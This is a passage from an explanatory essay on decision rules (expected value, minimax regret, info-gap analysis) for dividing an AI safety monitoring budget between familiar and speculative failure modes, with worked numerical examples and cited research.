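Suppose the team settles on 0.0255 for *p*, the midpoint of its range. The speculative failure then has an expected loss of 25.5, compared with 12 for the familiar one, so proportional allocation gives it 68 percent of the budget. That split averts 10.6, less than the 12.75 the team would avert by spending everything on the speculative failure. Now suppose the test for the speculative failure is so poor that the full budget averts only 5 percent of its loss instead of half. The expected loss hasn't changed,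 so the failure still gets 68 percent. The split averts only 2.8, while spending everything on the familiar failure would avert 6.

The team should instead compare how much extra loss the next unit of effort would avert. If failure *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and loss *L<sub>i</sub>*, and effort *x<sub>i</sub>* averts a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) of its expected loss, then at the best split

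$$p_i \times L_i \times f_i'(x_i) = \lambda$$

for every failure that gets some effort but not the whole budget. Here *f<sub>i</sub>*′ is the marginal effectiveness, the extra fraction of the loss that one more unit of effort would avert, and λ is the same number for all of them. If the product were higher for one failure than for another, the team could avert more harm by moving a unit of effort to it. A failure whose product is below λ even for the first unit gets nothing.

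Proportional allocation meets this condition in one special case. If marginal effectiveness is *k*/*x<sub>i</sub>*, with the same *k* for every failure, the best *x<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to *p<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>*. Under this assumption, each doubling of effort averts the same additional fraction of any failure's loss. That is a reasonable guess for similar tests, but a poor one for comparing a laboratory test with an attempt to detect a race between companies.

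*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) measured the effect of this mistake in simulations. Choosing projects by simple formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved only 60 percent of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent, except when the budget covered very few risks. Cox had made the simulations favourable to the simple formulas by assuming that the risks were independent and the projects did not interact.

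Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the size of each environmental risk with the staff, money and attention it devoted to that risk. The agency found that its resources did not go mainly to the risks its staff considered largest. This may have been a mistake, but the comparison alone can't show that it was, because the agency may have had no good way to reduce some of the largest risks.

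Estimating marginal effectiveness requires a model of how the harm happens. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one for cyberattacks that estimates each step of an attack for attackers with and without help from a language model. Analysts can then look for the bottleneck, the step where extra defence would prevent the most harm.

### Catastrophes that have to be survived together

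Adding up the losses averted makes sense for harms such as fraud, where preventing one case is worth about the same whatever else happens. It makes less sense if any one of several catastrophes would be final, because preventing one then helps only if people also survive the others. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) worked out how best to divide effort in that case, where the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Suppose the chance of surviving one risk is 4 percent and the chance of surviving another is 40 percent. Raising the first to 9 percent is better than raising the second to 80 percent, because the overall chance of survival is then 3.6 percent (0.09 × 0.40) instead of 3.2 percent (0.04 × 0.80).

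Elga and colleagues then asked 783 people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but not enough to those with the lowest chance of survival.

The correction is small for a team whose risks are each below about 10 percent. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga calculated that a small improvement to a 90 percent chance of survival is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement to a 99 percent chance. Ordinary addition is therefore accurate enough for the speculative failure, whose probability is at most 0.05.

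### Turning a range into one number

The formula for the loss averted, 6 + (500*p* − 6)*d*, rises in a straight line with *p*. Its expected value therefore depends only on the mean of *p*, and the shape of the distribution makes no difference. The team still needs that mean, and its evidence supports only the range from 0.001 to 0.05. Here are three ways to turn the range into one number:

| Method | Number used for *p* | Loss averted by watching the speculative failure | Better target |
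|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with all values equally likely | 0.0255 | 12.75 | Speculative |
| Mean, with equal ratios equally likely | 0.0125 | 6.26 | Speculative, narrowly |
| Geometric mean of the two ends | 0.0071 | 3.5 | Familiar |

The first two rows use the ordinary and logarithmic scales introduced earlier, and the geometric mean is the square root of 0.001 × 0.05. Watching the familiar failure averts 6, so the team's whole budget depends on a choice of method that its evidence can't settle. The result in the middle row is especially fragile, because lowering the top of the range from 0.05 to 0.047 would reduce the speculative failure's figure to 5.97, less than the familiar failure's 6.

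The second and third rows can also describe the same beliefs. If equal ratios are equally likely, the median of *p* is its geometric mean, 0.0071. A team with these beliefs thinks there is a 64 percent chance that the familiar failure is the better target. It should still narrowly prefer to monitor the speculative one, because the gain from doing so is much larger when *p* is high.

The same survey answers can give very different estimates of the risk from AI, depending on how they are averaged. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by Alex Bates, starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which six things must all go wrong before an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe if people build such AI.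 Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher, and the geometric mean was 1.6 percent.

The results are low because they come from multiplying probabilities. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give a total of about 1 percent, and later steps cannot raise it because no probability can exceed 100 percent.

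Critics accepted that the results were widely spread but objected to basing decisions on 1.6 percent. One critic put the ordinary mean of the simulated results at 9.65 percent. For a team that maximizes expected value, the critics are right. Suppose half of 100 teams face a *p* of 0.001 and half a *p* of 0.05, and no team can tell which it faces. If they all watch the speculative failure, the total harm they can expect to avert is 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 25 = 1,275, compared with 600 if they all watch the familiar one. Using the ordinary mean of *p*, 0.0255, gives the same total of 1,275, whereas using the geometric mean would have led all 100 teams to watch the familiar failure.

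Bates put little weight on the 1.6 percent figure and considered the spread of results more important. The best policy for a dangerous world and the best policy for a safe one may both be better than a policy designed for the average. Bates also listed weaknesses in the method, which assumes that the answers to different steps are uncorrelated and relies on a single model. Critics added that a model with several separate routes to catastrophe would give higher figures.

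The geometric mean is easier to justify when a team is pooling the opinions of several forecasters. Suppose the range comes from two experts, one who says 1 in 1,000 and one who says 1 in 20. A common method is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives a probability of about 0.0072, which ranks the familiar failure higher, while the ordinary mean of their probabilities ranks the speculative one higher. If the team thinks one of the experts has the right model but can't tell which, the ordinary mean is the natural choice. If it thinks both are making noisy guesses at the same order of magnitude, the geometric mean is more plausible, although a single expert who answers zero makes the pooled figure zero.

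### Diminishing returns

The all-or-nothing recommendations come from the assumption that the last unit of effort does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that the loss averted rises with the square root of the effort, so that half the budget achieves about 71 percent of what the whole budget would. With a mean *p* of 0.0255, the team averts

$$6\sqrt{1-d} + 12.75\sqrt{d}$$

The next unit of effort is worth 3/√(1 − *d*) on the familiar failure and 6.375/√*d* on the speculative one. These are equal when *d*/(1 − *d*) = (12.75/6)², or *d* = 0.82, so the team should give 82 percent of its budget to the speculative failure. This split averts 14.1 in total. The proportional split, which gives the speculative failure 68 percent, averts 13.9, so the advice in ISO 31000 does almost as well here.

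Diminishing returns also make the choice of average less important. With the other two values of *p*, the best shares for the speculative failure are 52 and 26 percent. If 0.0255 were the right mean, a team that chose 52 percent would avert 13.4, only 5 percent below the best possible, and a team that chose 26 percent would end up 17 percent below it.

The remote failure would get only about a tenth of one percent of the budget, even at its highest probability. It gets that much only because the square root makes the first bit of effort on anything extremely valuable. In practice, a test has a minimum useful size, and a tenth of a percent would be too little for one.

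### The case for stating a probability

The usual defence of expected value is Bayesian, which means that it treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as they learn. It builds on Friedman's point that choices imply probabilities. With the square-root returns, the mean of *p* that a split implies is

$$\bar{p} = 0.012\sqrt{\frac{d}{1-d}}$$

A team that gives the speculative failure 10 percent of its budget is acting as if the mean were 0.004, and one that divides the budget evenly is acting as if it were 0.012. A share of 95 percent implies a mean of 0.052, which is outside the range the team accepts, so a slightly lower share would do better at every value of *p* in that range. The team can find this mistake without agreeing on a probability, but only if it calculates the mean that its split implies.

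Savage gave this defence a mathematical basis. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency requirements acts as if they had definite probabilities and were maximizing an expected value. His theorem does not determine what those probabilities should be, so two consistent teams with the same evidence can spend their budgets in opposite ways.

A stated number makes disagreements easier to see, as forecasters have argued, but it doesn't show how confident the team is in that number. A team with excellent evidence that *p* is 0.0255 and a team torn between 0.001 and 0.05 would choose the same split, although the second has far more reason to gather better information first.

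### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

An outcome that almost certainly won't happen can still make an expected value very large. Suppose a team member describes a failure that would cause a loss of a trillion, and nobody is willing to put its probability below one in a billion. At that probability, its expected loss is 1,000. If spending the full budget on watching this failure averted half of that, it would avert 500, at least 20 times as much as watching the speculative one. If a colleague objects, the team member can describe a larger loss. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

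The problem can arise in real safety work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, says that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity term in a risk assessment look infinite. If a team treated the loss as infinite, it couldn't rank catastrophes, since 1 percent of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite.

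One solution is to cap the size of a loss. If the cap in the example were a million, and the budget averted half of that loss, a failure would need a probability above 0.000012 to be a better target than the familiar one. People disagree about where to set the cap, particularly about whether to count all the future generations who would never live.

Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This works badly for a list of failure modes because the team decides how finely to divide the list. A catastrophe with a 1 in 20,000 chance is above the threshold, but if the team lists it as 100 separate routes, each with a 1 in 2 million chance, every route falls below the threshold.

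Some philosophers accept the conclusion instead. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's work defines *fanaticism* as the view that for any guaranteed amount of moral value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse, though most people find fanaticism hard to believe. Someone who always accepts a slightly lower probability in return for a vastly larger benefit will move step by step from a certainty to a minute chance, so anyone who rejects fanaticism must refuse some of these trades, however attractive. Wilkinson argues that they must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their rankings will also depend on remote events that their choice cannot affect, such as what happened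 in ancient Egypt.

Monitoring teams can avoid much of this problem because the expected-value calculation also includes marginal effectiveness. The stranger the imagined failure, the less reason there is to think that a test would detect it or that anyone could respond. The main AI catastrophes that experts worry about are also much more probable than the mugger's reward. The Delphi panel's lowest estimate, with mitigations, was about 5 percent. A team that gives such failures a large share of its budget isn't being fanatical, though it may be wrong about the probability.

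### The options that look best

A team that can study eight of forty failures will naturally pick the eight with the highest estimates of loss averted. Those estimates are also the most likely to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, it turns out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

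In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than expected. This disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, though more slowly than they first reported, because their simulation had an error (Smith and Winkler 2007). When the true values are 1 apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent.

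The curse is an error in the estimate of how well the chosen option will do, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), and it does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the team has no other reason to tell the options apart, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice. But the monitoring team is comparing a familiar failure that has good records with a speculative one that has almost none, so the curse can change the ranking.

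Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, and to move the less reliable estimates further. If the true values of the candidates average *m* with a standard deviation of *s*, and the estimate has an error with a standard deviation of *e*, the adjusted estimate in the simplest case is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

Suppose *m* is 6 and *s* is 3. A speculative failure with an estimate of 12.75 and an error of 6 falls to 7.35. A better-understood failure with an estimate of 9 and an error of 1 falls only to 8.7, so it is now the better target.

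The blogger titotal (2026) applied this idea to lists of threats to humanity in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* In titotal's simulation, someone estimates the danger of 100 threats, and about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The top-ranked threat is typically overestimated by a factor of more than 50,000. In another version, half the threats are "grounded", with errors ten times smaller than those for the speculative half. The top speculative threat then looks 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but is actually about a quarter as dangerous.

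The 50,000 figure depends heavily on the assumptions. One commenter pointed out that the true dangers of most simulated threats differed by a factor of only about 100, while the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude, so the errors were bound to decide the ranking. When titotal reran the model with a wider range of true dangers and smaller errors, the typical overestimate fell to somewhat over 100 times. Another commenter asked where *m* would come from. Someone comparing health charities knows roughly how good a typical one is, but nobody has a comparable record of typical threats to humanity. The direction of the bias is more convincing than its size. Other things being equal, a team should trust a high estimate less if it rests on less evidence.

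Underestimates may be a bigger problem for monitoring than overestimates. A year of study has a fair chance of exposing an overestimate, but a failure that the team underestimates drops off the monitoring list and stays poorly understood.

### Risk matrices

Many organizations avoid exact probabilities by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a score or a colour, and risks in red cells get attention first. The matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, even though it resembles a rough expected-value calculation.

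Suppose a team uses a matrix to score likelihood as 1 below 0.01, 2 from 0.01 to 0.1, and 3 above 0.1. They score severity as 1 for losses below 100, 2 from 100 to 5,000, and 3 above 5,000, then multiply the two scores.

| Failure | Likelihood score | Severity score | Total | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Speculative, if *p* = 0.009 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Speculative, if *p* = 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
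| Remote | 1 | 3 | 3 | At most 1 |

The familiar and remote failures rank equally, although the familiar one has at least 12 times the expected loss. With *p* at 0.009, the speculative failure ranks below the remote one. Cox showed in 2008 that such errors are common. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10 percent. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses one of Cox's examples, about fuel leaks and a US military standard, to show how a matrix can reverse the order of two hazards.

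Risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Cox found that ranking by matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. A list of AI failures that runs from invented citations to engineered pandemics also mixes the two.

These faults come from the bands, so a team can avoid them by multiplying its probability and harm estimates directly. If it has only a range for an estimate, it can do the calculation with both ends.

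## What does minimising the largest regret recommend?

A team that does its calculation at each end of a range can get opposite answers, as in the example with two failures. Minimax regret lets the team choose a split without deciding how likely either end is.

*Regret* is the gap, in a given state, between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. A team that watches only the familiar failure averts 6. If *p* turns out to be 0.05, it could have averted 25 by watching the speculative one, so its regret is 19. If *p* is 0.001, it has no regret. *Minimax regret* is the rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the monitoring budget, this means finding the share *d* that solves

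$$\min_{d}\;\max_{p}\;\left[\max_{d'} A(d',p) - A(d,p)\right]$$

Here *d*′ is the split that someone who knew *p* would choose, so the expression in brackets is the regret. The economist Charles Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, uses the word as shorthand for how far a decision could fall short of the best one, not for an emotion.

### Savage's reading of Wald

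The rule goes back to Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald had proposed picking the option with the smallest maximum loss. Savage pointed out that "loss" could mean either how badly things turn out or how much worse they turn out than they would have under the best available option. The two meanings agree only if the best option in each state loses nothing. Savage thought Wald's rule was defensible only with the second meaning, which is regret. With the first meaning, the rule is maximin, which Savage called "ultra-pessimistic". He complained that it could lead people to act as if they were completely ignorant, however many relevant experiments they had done.

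Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, include an example of this. A health planner knows how often the standard treatment works but not how often a new one does, and can run a trial of the new one. Under maximin, the planner keeps the standard treatment whatever the trial shows, because the planner judges every policy by the cases where the new treatment is worse. Under minimax regret, the planner uses the new treatment roughly when its success rate in the trial is higher than the standard treatment's known rate.

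Economists still choose the rule for this reason. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study how someone should learn from data of unknown quality. They reject maximin because a maximin learner would plan for the worst case, in which the data are worthless, and so ignore them.

Minimax regret can have the same fault. Manski's slides list a result by the economist Jörg Stoye in which a planner using the rule ignores all the data. This happens when patients differ on a continuous scale, such as exact age, and the planner assumes nothing about how results for one kind of patient bear on another. A monitoring team would be in a similar position if it assumed no connection between last year's model and this year's.

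### Solving the example

If *p* is above the threshold of 0.012, the best plan is to spend everything on the speculative failure, and a team that gives it only a share *d* has a regret of (500*p* − 6)(1 − *d*). This is largest at the top of the range, where it equals 19(1 − *d*). If *p* is below 0.012, the best plan is to spend everything on the familiar failure, and the regret is (6 − 500*p*)*d*. This is largest at the bottom of the range, where it equals 5.5*d*. The team therefore needs to check only the two ends of the range to find a plan's largest regret.

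| Share to the speculative failure | Regret if *p* = 0.001 | Regret if *p* = 0.05 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 2.75 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| *d* = 0.776 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| *d* = 1 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Raising *d* reduces one regret and increases the other, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

$$19(1-d) = 5.5d, \qquad d = \frac{19}{24.5} \approx 0.776$$

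The team therefore gives about 78 percent of its budget to the speculative failure and 22 percent to the familiar one. It averts 1.7 if *p* is 0.001 and 20.7 if *p* is 0.05. Either way, this is 4.27 less than it could have averted if it had known *p*.

No other split can guarantee a smaller regret. A team member who thinks *p* has a 22.4 percent chance of being 0.05 and a 77.6 percent chance of being 0.001 would put its mean at 0.012. They would therefore expect every split to avert the same amount, and each split would have an expected regret of 4.27. A split's largest regret cannot be smaller than its expected regret, so it is at least 4.27 for every split.

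Savage defended the rule as one for groups, because their members hold different probabilities and somebody would otherwise have to decide whose to use. He thought individuals didn't need it because they could always form their own probabilities. Suppose the two ends of the range come from different experts on a team. The expert with the low estimate wants to spend everything on the familiar failure, and the other wants to spend everything on the speculative one. Under the 78/22 split, each thinks the team is giving up 4.27, so neither has to concede more than the other.

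### Why the team splits its budget

A team that maximizes expected value splits its budget only when returns diminish, but a team using minimax regret splits it even with constant returns.

The two rules differ because they combine the states differently. Expected value is an average of straight lines in *d*. That average is also a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. The largest regret is the higher of two lines, one falling and one rising, so its lowest point is where they cross.

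Manski studied the same problem for medical treatments. A planner has to divide a population of similar patients between treatments A and B without knowing which is better on average. Giving everyone A is a serious mistake if B is better, and giving everyone B is a serious mistake if A is better. By dividing the patients, the planner is sure to make some of each mistake but avoids the worst version of both. Manski proved that the planner should give treatment B to the fraction

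$$\frac{M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)}$$

where *M*(*B*) is the most by which B could be better than A, and *M*(*A*) is the most by which A could be better than B. If A is watching the familiar failure and B is watching the speculative one, *M*(*A*) is 5.5 and *M*(*B*) is 19, which gives 19/24.5 again. Each option's share is thus in proportion to how much the team could lose by neglecting it.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the largest regret under the best split as *M*(*A*)*M*(*B*)/[*M*(*A*) + *M*(*B*)], or 4.27 in the example. If the planner has to choose one treatment for everyone, the largest regret under the best choice is the smaller of *M*(*A*) and *M*(*B*), or 5.5. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) discusses laws and norms that force planners to make a single choice by requiring them to treat equals equally. A monitoring team might also have to choose one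 failure, for example because it has money for only one specialist, and it would then spend everything on the speculative failure.

Manski reports that people readily accept diversification for investors but find it controversial for patients, since some will get the worse treatment by chance. He answers that all the patients have the same chance of each treatment beforehand. The objection is weaker for monitoring, because splitting it between two failure modes gives some protection against both.

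An investor who maximizes expected utility diversifies only if sufficiently averse to risk. Under minimax regret, the planner diversifies even without such aversion, but the size of the split still depends on how the planner values results. Suppose the monitoring team values results by the logarithm of the loss averted, so that going from 1 to 2 is as good as going from 10 to 20. Under Manski's formula for that case, the speculative failure gets only 45 percent. Under minimax regret, the team needs to know how much better one result is than another, whereas a maximin team needs only to rank them.

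Diminishing returns also change the split. With the square-root returns from the previous section, the two largest regrets are equal, at only 2.05, when the speculative failure gets 65 percent.

### Loss averted and loss suffered

Under maximin, the team would put all its monitoring into the familiar failure if it counted loss averted, and all of it into the speculative one if it counted loss suffered. Minimax regret gives the same answer either way.

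The expected loss suffered is the loss without any monitoring, 12 + 1000*p*, minus the loss averted. The first part depends on the state, but the team's choice doesn't affect it, so it appears in both the result of the chosen split and the result of the best split. It cancels out when the team subtracts one from the other:

$$\left[12+1000p-A(d,p)\right]-\left[12+1000p-\max_{d'}A(d',p)\right]=\max_{d'}A(d',p)-A(d,p)$$

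At *p* = 0.05, for example, the loss suffered is 56 − 19*d* and its minimum is 37, so the regret is 19(1 − *d*), as before. At *p* = 0.001, the loss suffered is 7 + 5.5*d* and its minimum is 7, so the regret is again 5.5*d*.

The same cancellation removes any harm the team can't affect. If the team learned of a possible catastrophe that no monitoring could detect or prevent, the worst outcome would be much worse but every regret would stay the same. This seems right for a team dividing a fixed budget, since no division would make that catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Ignoring the catastrophe would be a poor way to decide whether to build the model at all, because that choice affects whether it can happen.

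The cancellation works only if the team adds and subtracts losses on an ordinary scale. A team that used logarithms would again get different answers from the two counts.

### How much depends on the bounds

A team using minimax regret doesn't need a probability for each value of *p*, but it must decide which values are possible. If the team raises the top of its range from 0.05 to 0.10, watching the speculative failure could avert 50, which is 44 more than watching the familiar one. The speculative failure's share then becomes 44/(44 + 5.5), or 88.9 percent.

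| Highest value of *p* | Share to the speculative failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42% | 2.3 |
| 0.03 | 62% | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 4.3 |
| 0.10 | 89% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 99% | 5.4 |

The bottom of the range matters much less. If the team lowers it from 0.001 to zero, the speculative failure's share falls only from 77.6 to 76 percent.

A team member who wants more money for the speculative failure therefore only has to argue that a higher *p* can't be ruled out, which is much easier than arguing that it is likely. In the last row, the team rules out nothing and spends almost everything on the speculative failure. The bounds affect the allocation much as probabilities did under expected value. Setting them also takes some judgement about probability, because a team that leaves 0.10 out of its range presumably considers it too unlikely to include.

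Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of states, even if nothing else changes. They warn against claiming knowledge one doesn't have by making the set too small, and against throwing away credible information by making it too large. Savage had seen a similar difficulty with groups. A group using the rule doesn't have to weigh its members' opinions against each other, but somebody still has to decide which are reasonable enough to count.

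Sometimes people can get the bounds from data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes partial identification, in which researchers combine data with only the assumptions they find credible and report the range of values that are still possible. Suppose a developer samples conversations to see how often people use its model for scams. Reviewers can classify 95 percent of the conversations, and 1 percent of those are scams. If none of the unclassified conversations are scams, the true share is 0.95 percent, and if all of them are, it is 5.95 percent. Reading more conversations won't narrow this range if reviewers still can't classify one in twenty.

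This works for a familiar failure, but for a speculative one there may be no conversations to sample, and the team has to rely on expert opinion. If it used the middle half of the experts' estimates as its range, it would ignore the other half.

Minimax regret depends only on the ends of the range, so the team may also fail to respond to good evidence about the values in between. Suppose new research convinces everyone that *p* is almost certainly about 0.005, though nobody can exclude 0.05. A team maximizing expected value would move its whole budget to the familiar failure, but a team using minimax regret would leave the split at 78/22, which is hard to defend if the evidence is good.

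However, small changes in the bounds change the split only slightly. Lowering the top of the range from 0.05 to 0.047 could make a team that maximises expected value move its entire budget, but under this rule it lowers the speculative failure's share only from 77.6 to 76.1 percent. A team that revises its estimates every few months, as AI forecasters have been doing, might reasonably prefer the rule for this reason alone.

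### How a new option can reverse the order of old ones

An option's regret depends on the best alternative, so adding an alternative can change that regret. Suppose the team can watch only one of two failures. The largest regret is 19 for watching the familiar failure and 5.5 for watching the speculative one, so the team chooses the speculative one.

The team might also consider a third failure, about which it knows very little. Watching it could avert anything from 0 to 50, whatever *p* is. If it would avert 50, a team that watched the familiar failure would have a regret of 44. A team that watched the speculative failure could have averted as little as 0.5, for a regret of 49.5. The familiar failure now ranks above the speculative one, although the team has learned nothing new about either.

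The team would choose the third failure, whose largest regret is only 25, so it might not care how the other two rank. But suppose watching the third failure could avert at most 22.

| Failure watched | Largest regret with two failures | With a third that averts 0 to 50 | With a third that averts 0 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 19 | 44 | 19 |
| Speculative | 5.5 | 49.5 | 21.5 |
| Third | Not on the list | 25 | 25 |

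When the list contains only the speculative failure and the familiar one, the team watches the speculative failure. Adding the weaker third failure switches its choice to the familiar one, even though the team never chooses to watch the third.

Adding the third failure leads a team that must choose only one to spend its whole budget on the familiar failure, but a team that can split its budget stops funding the familiar failure, which had 22 percent before. The split that makes the largest regret as small as possible is now 54 percent for the speculative failure and 46 percent for the third, with a largest regret of 11.6.

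A new option can have such effects only if it is the best target in at least one state. The remote failure from the section on worst cases, where monitoring would avert at most 0.5, is never the best target, so adding it changes nothing. A list of speculative AI failures probably contains many that would be the best target in some state.

A computer can easily find the best split for a list of forty failures if returns are constant and each failure has a separate range. But *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) warns that minimax-regret problems are often hard to solve, and that the rule can allow many solutions. A team might then need a second rule to choose among them.

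### Replies to Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection about new options in 1954, in a passage quoted in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008). He described a case in which people using the rule choose the third of four strategies, but choose the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He considered this a very serious fault, because an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. People who maximise expected value always satisfy it, because the expected value of each option doesn't depend on which others are available.

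Manski replies that Chernoff gave no reason for the principle beyond finding it compelling, and didn't show that people who break it end up worse off. Manski thinks a decision rule should help people do well in the choice they actually face. A farmer deciding between corn and soy wants a good profit from one of those crops, and doesn't need the choice to be consistent with what they would have planted from some other list. On this view, when nothing is known about the probabilities, the only requirement everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options. Manski regards minimax regret and expected value as two of several reasonable ways to choose among the rest.

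Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of independence to identify ambiguity. If someone's choice between two options changes when a third appears, they may have no definite probabilities. The reversals would then reflect the team's ignorance more than a mistake in its reasoning, although this doesn't show that the resulting choice is a good one.

Savage saw the rule as a group compromise, which suggests another reply, perhaps the best one for a monitoring team. Suppose some members believe that watching the third failure would avert 22. Once it is on the list, those members give something up whenever the team watches anything else. The earlier compromise may no longer be fair, so it is not strange for the group to choose a different one.

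Manski's reply is convincing for the farmer, who has a short list of crops and no control over what is on it. But a monitoring team writes its own list, so before it can appeal to the choice it actually faces, it has to decide whether to include a third failure that one member thought of last week. Members who want to protect the budget for one failure could do so by proposing another that they never expect anyone to study. To limit this, the team could agree on what counts as a credible and workable option before anyone calculates a regret, then check whether its budget split changes much when it drops the most doubtful options.

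## What does info-gap analysis recommend?

A team using *info-gap analysis* starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong that estimate could be before a plan stops meeting a stated requirement. Unlike under minimax regret, the team doesn't have to decide which values of *p* are possible. It also scores each plan separately, so adding a third failure doesn't change the order of the first two, whereas under minimax regret a new failure can reverse it. But someone has to choose the requirement, and in the example with two failures that choice can move the whole budget from one failure to the other.

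### How the method works

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis. His *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) starts with a beam that has to carry an uncertain load. The designer has a typical figure for the load but doesn't know how far the real load might be from it. The "info-gap" is the difference between what the designer knows and what they would need to know for a fully competent design. Ben-Haim calculates how far the load could be from the typical figure before the beam fails, and prefers the design that tolerates the largest error. This doesn't require guessing the largest possible load.

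Besides a model of how each option performs, the calculation needs three parts:

- a best estimate of the uncertain quantity
- a family of sets that widen around the estimate, each containing all the narrower ones, with no limit on how wide they get
- a requirement that the outcome has to meet

An option's *robustness* is the width of the widest set within which it always meets the requirement.

Suppose the monitoring team's best estimate of *p* is 0.02. Let *h* be the largest fractional error, so that the set for *h* = 0.5 runs from 0.01 to 0.03. If the team requires its monitoring to avert a loss of at least *r*, the danger is that *p* is lower than the estimate. The lowest value in each set is 0.02(1 − *h*), and there a plan that gives the speculative failure a share *d* averts

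$$6(1-d)+500\times 0.02\,(1-h)\,d = 6+4d-10hd$$

Setting this equal to *r* and solving for *h* gives the robustness:

$$\hat{h}(d,r)=\frac{6+4d-r}{10d}$$

If the result is negative, the plan fails even when the estimate is right, so its robustness is zero. If the result is 1 or more, the plan can't fail, because *p* can't be below zero.

| Share to the speculative failure | Loss averted if *p* = 0.02 | Robustness at *r* = 5 | Robustness at *r* = 6 | Robustness at *r* = 7 |
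|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| *d* = 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A plan's robustness falls as the team demands more of it, and reaches zero when the team demands exactly what the plan would achieve at the best estimate. Watching only the speculative failure should avert 10, but if the team needs all 10, even the slightest overestimate of *p* makes the plan fail. Ben-Haim uses this to criticise picking whichever option has the best predicted outcome.

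The last two rows change places at *r* = 6. A 40 percent error lowers *p* from 0.02 to 0.012, where every split averts 6. Moving money to the familiar failure increases robustness if a team needs less than 6, and moving it to the speculative one does so if the team needs more. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) calls this kind of choice an "innovation dilemma", in which one option looks better but is much less certain, and which to choose depends on what the chooser needs. According to the lecture notes, the method doesn't single out one rational decision.

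### Windfalls

Errors in the estimate can also be favourable. *Opportuneness* is the smallest error that would make some much better outcome possible, so lower is better. If the team counts averting 15 as a windfall, opportuneness is 0.5 for watching only the speculative failure and 1.4 for an even split. Watching only the familiar failure can never avert 15.

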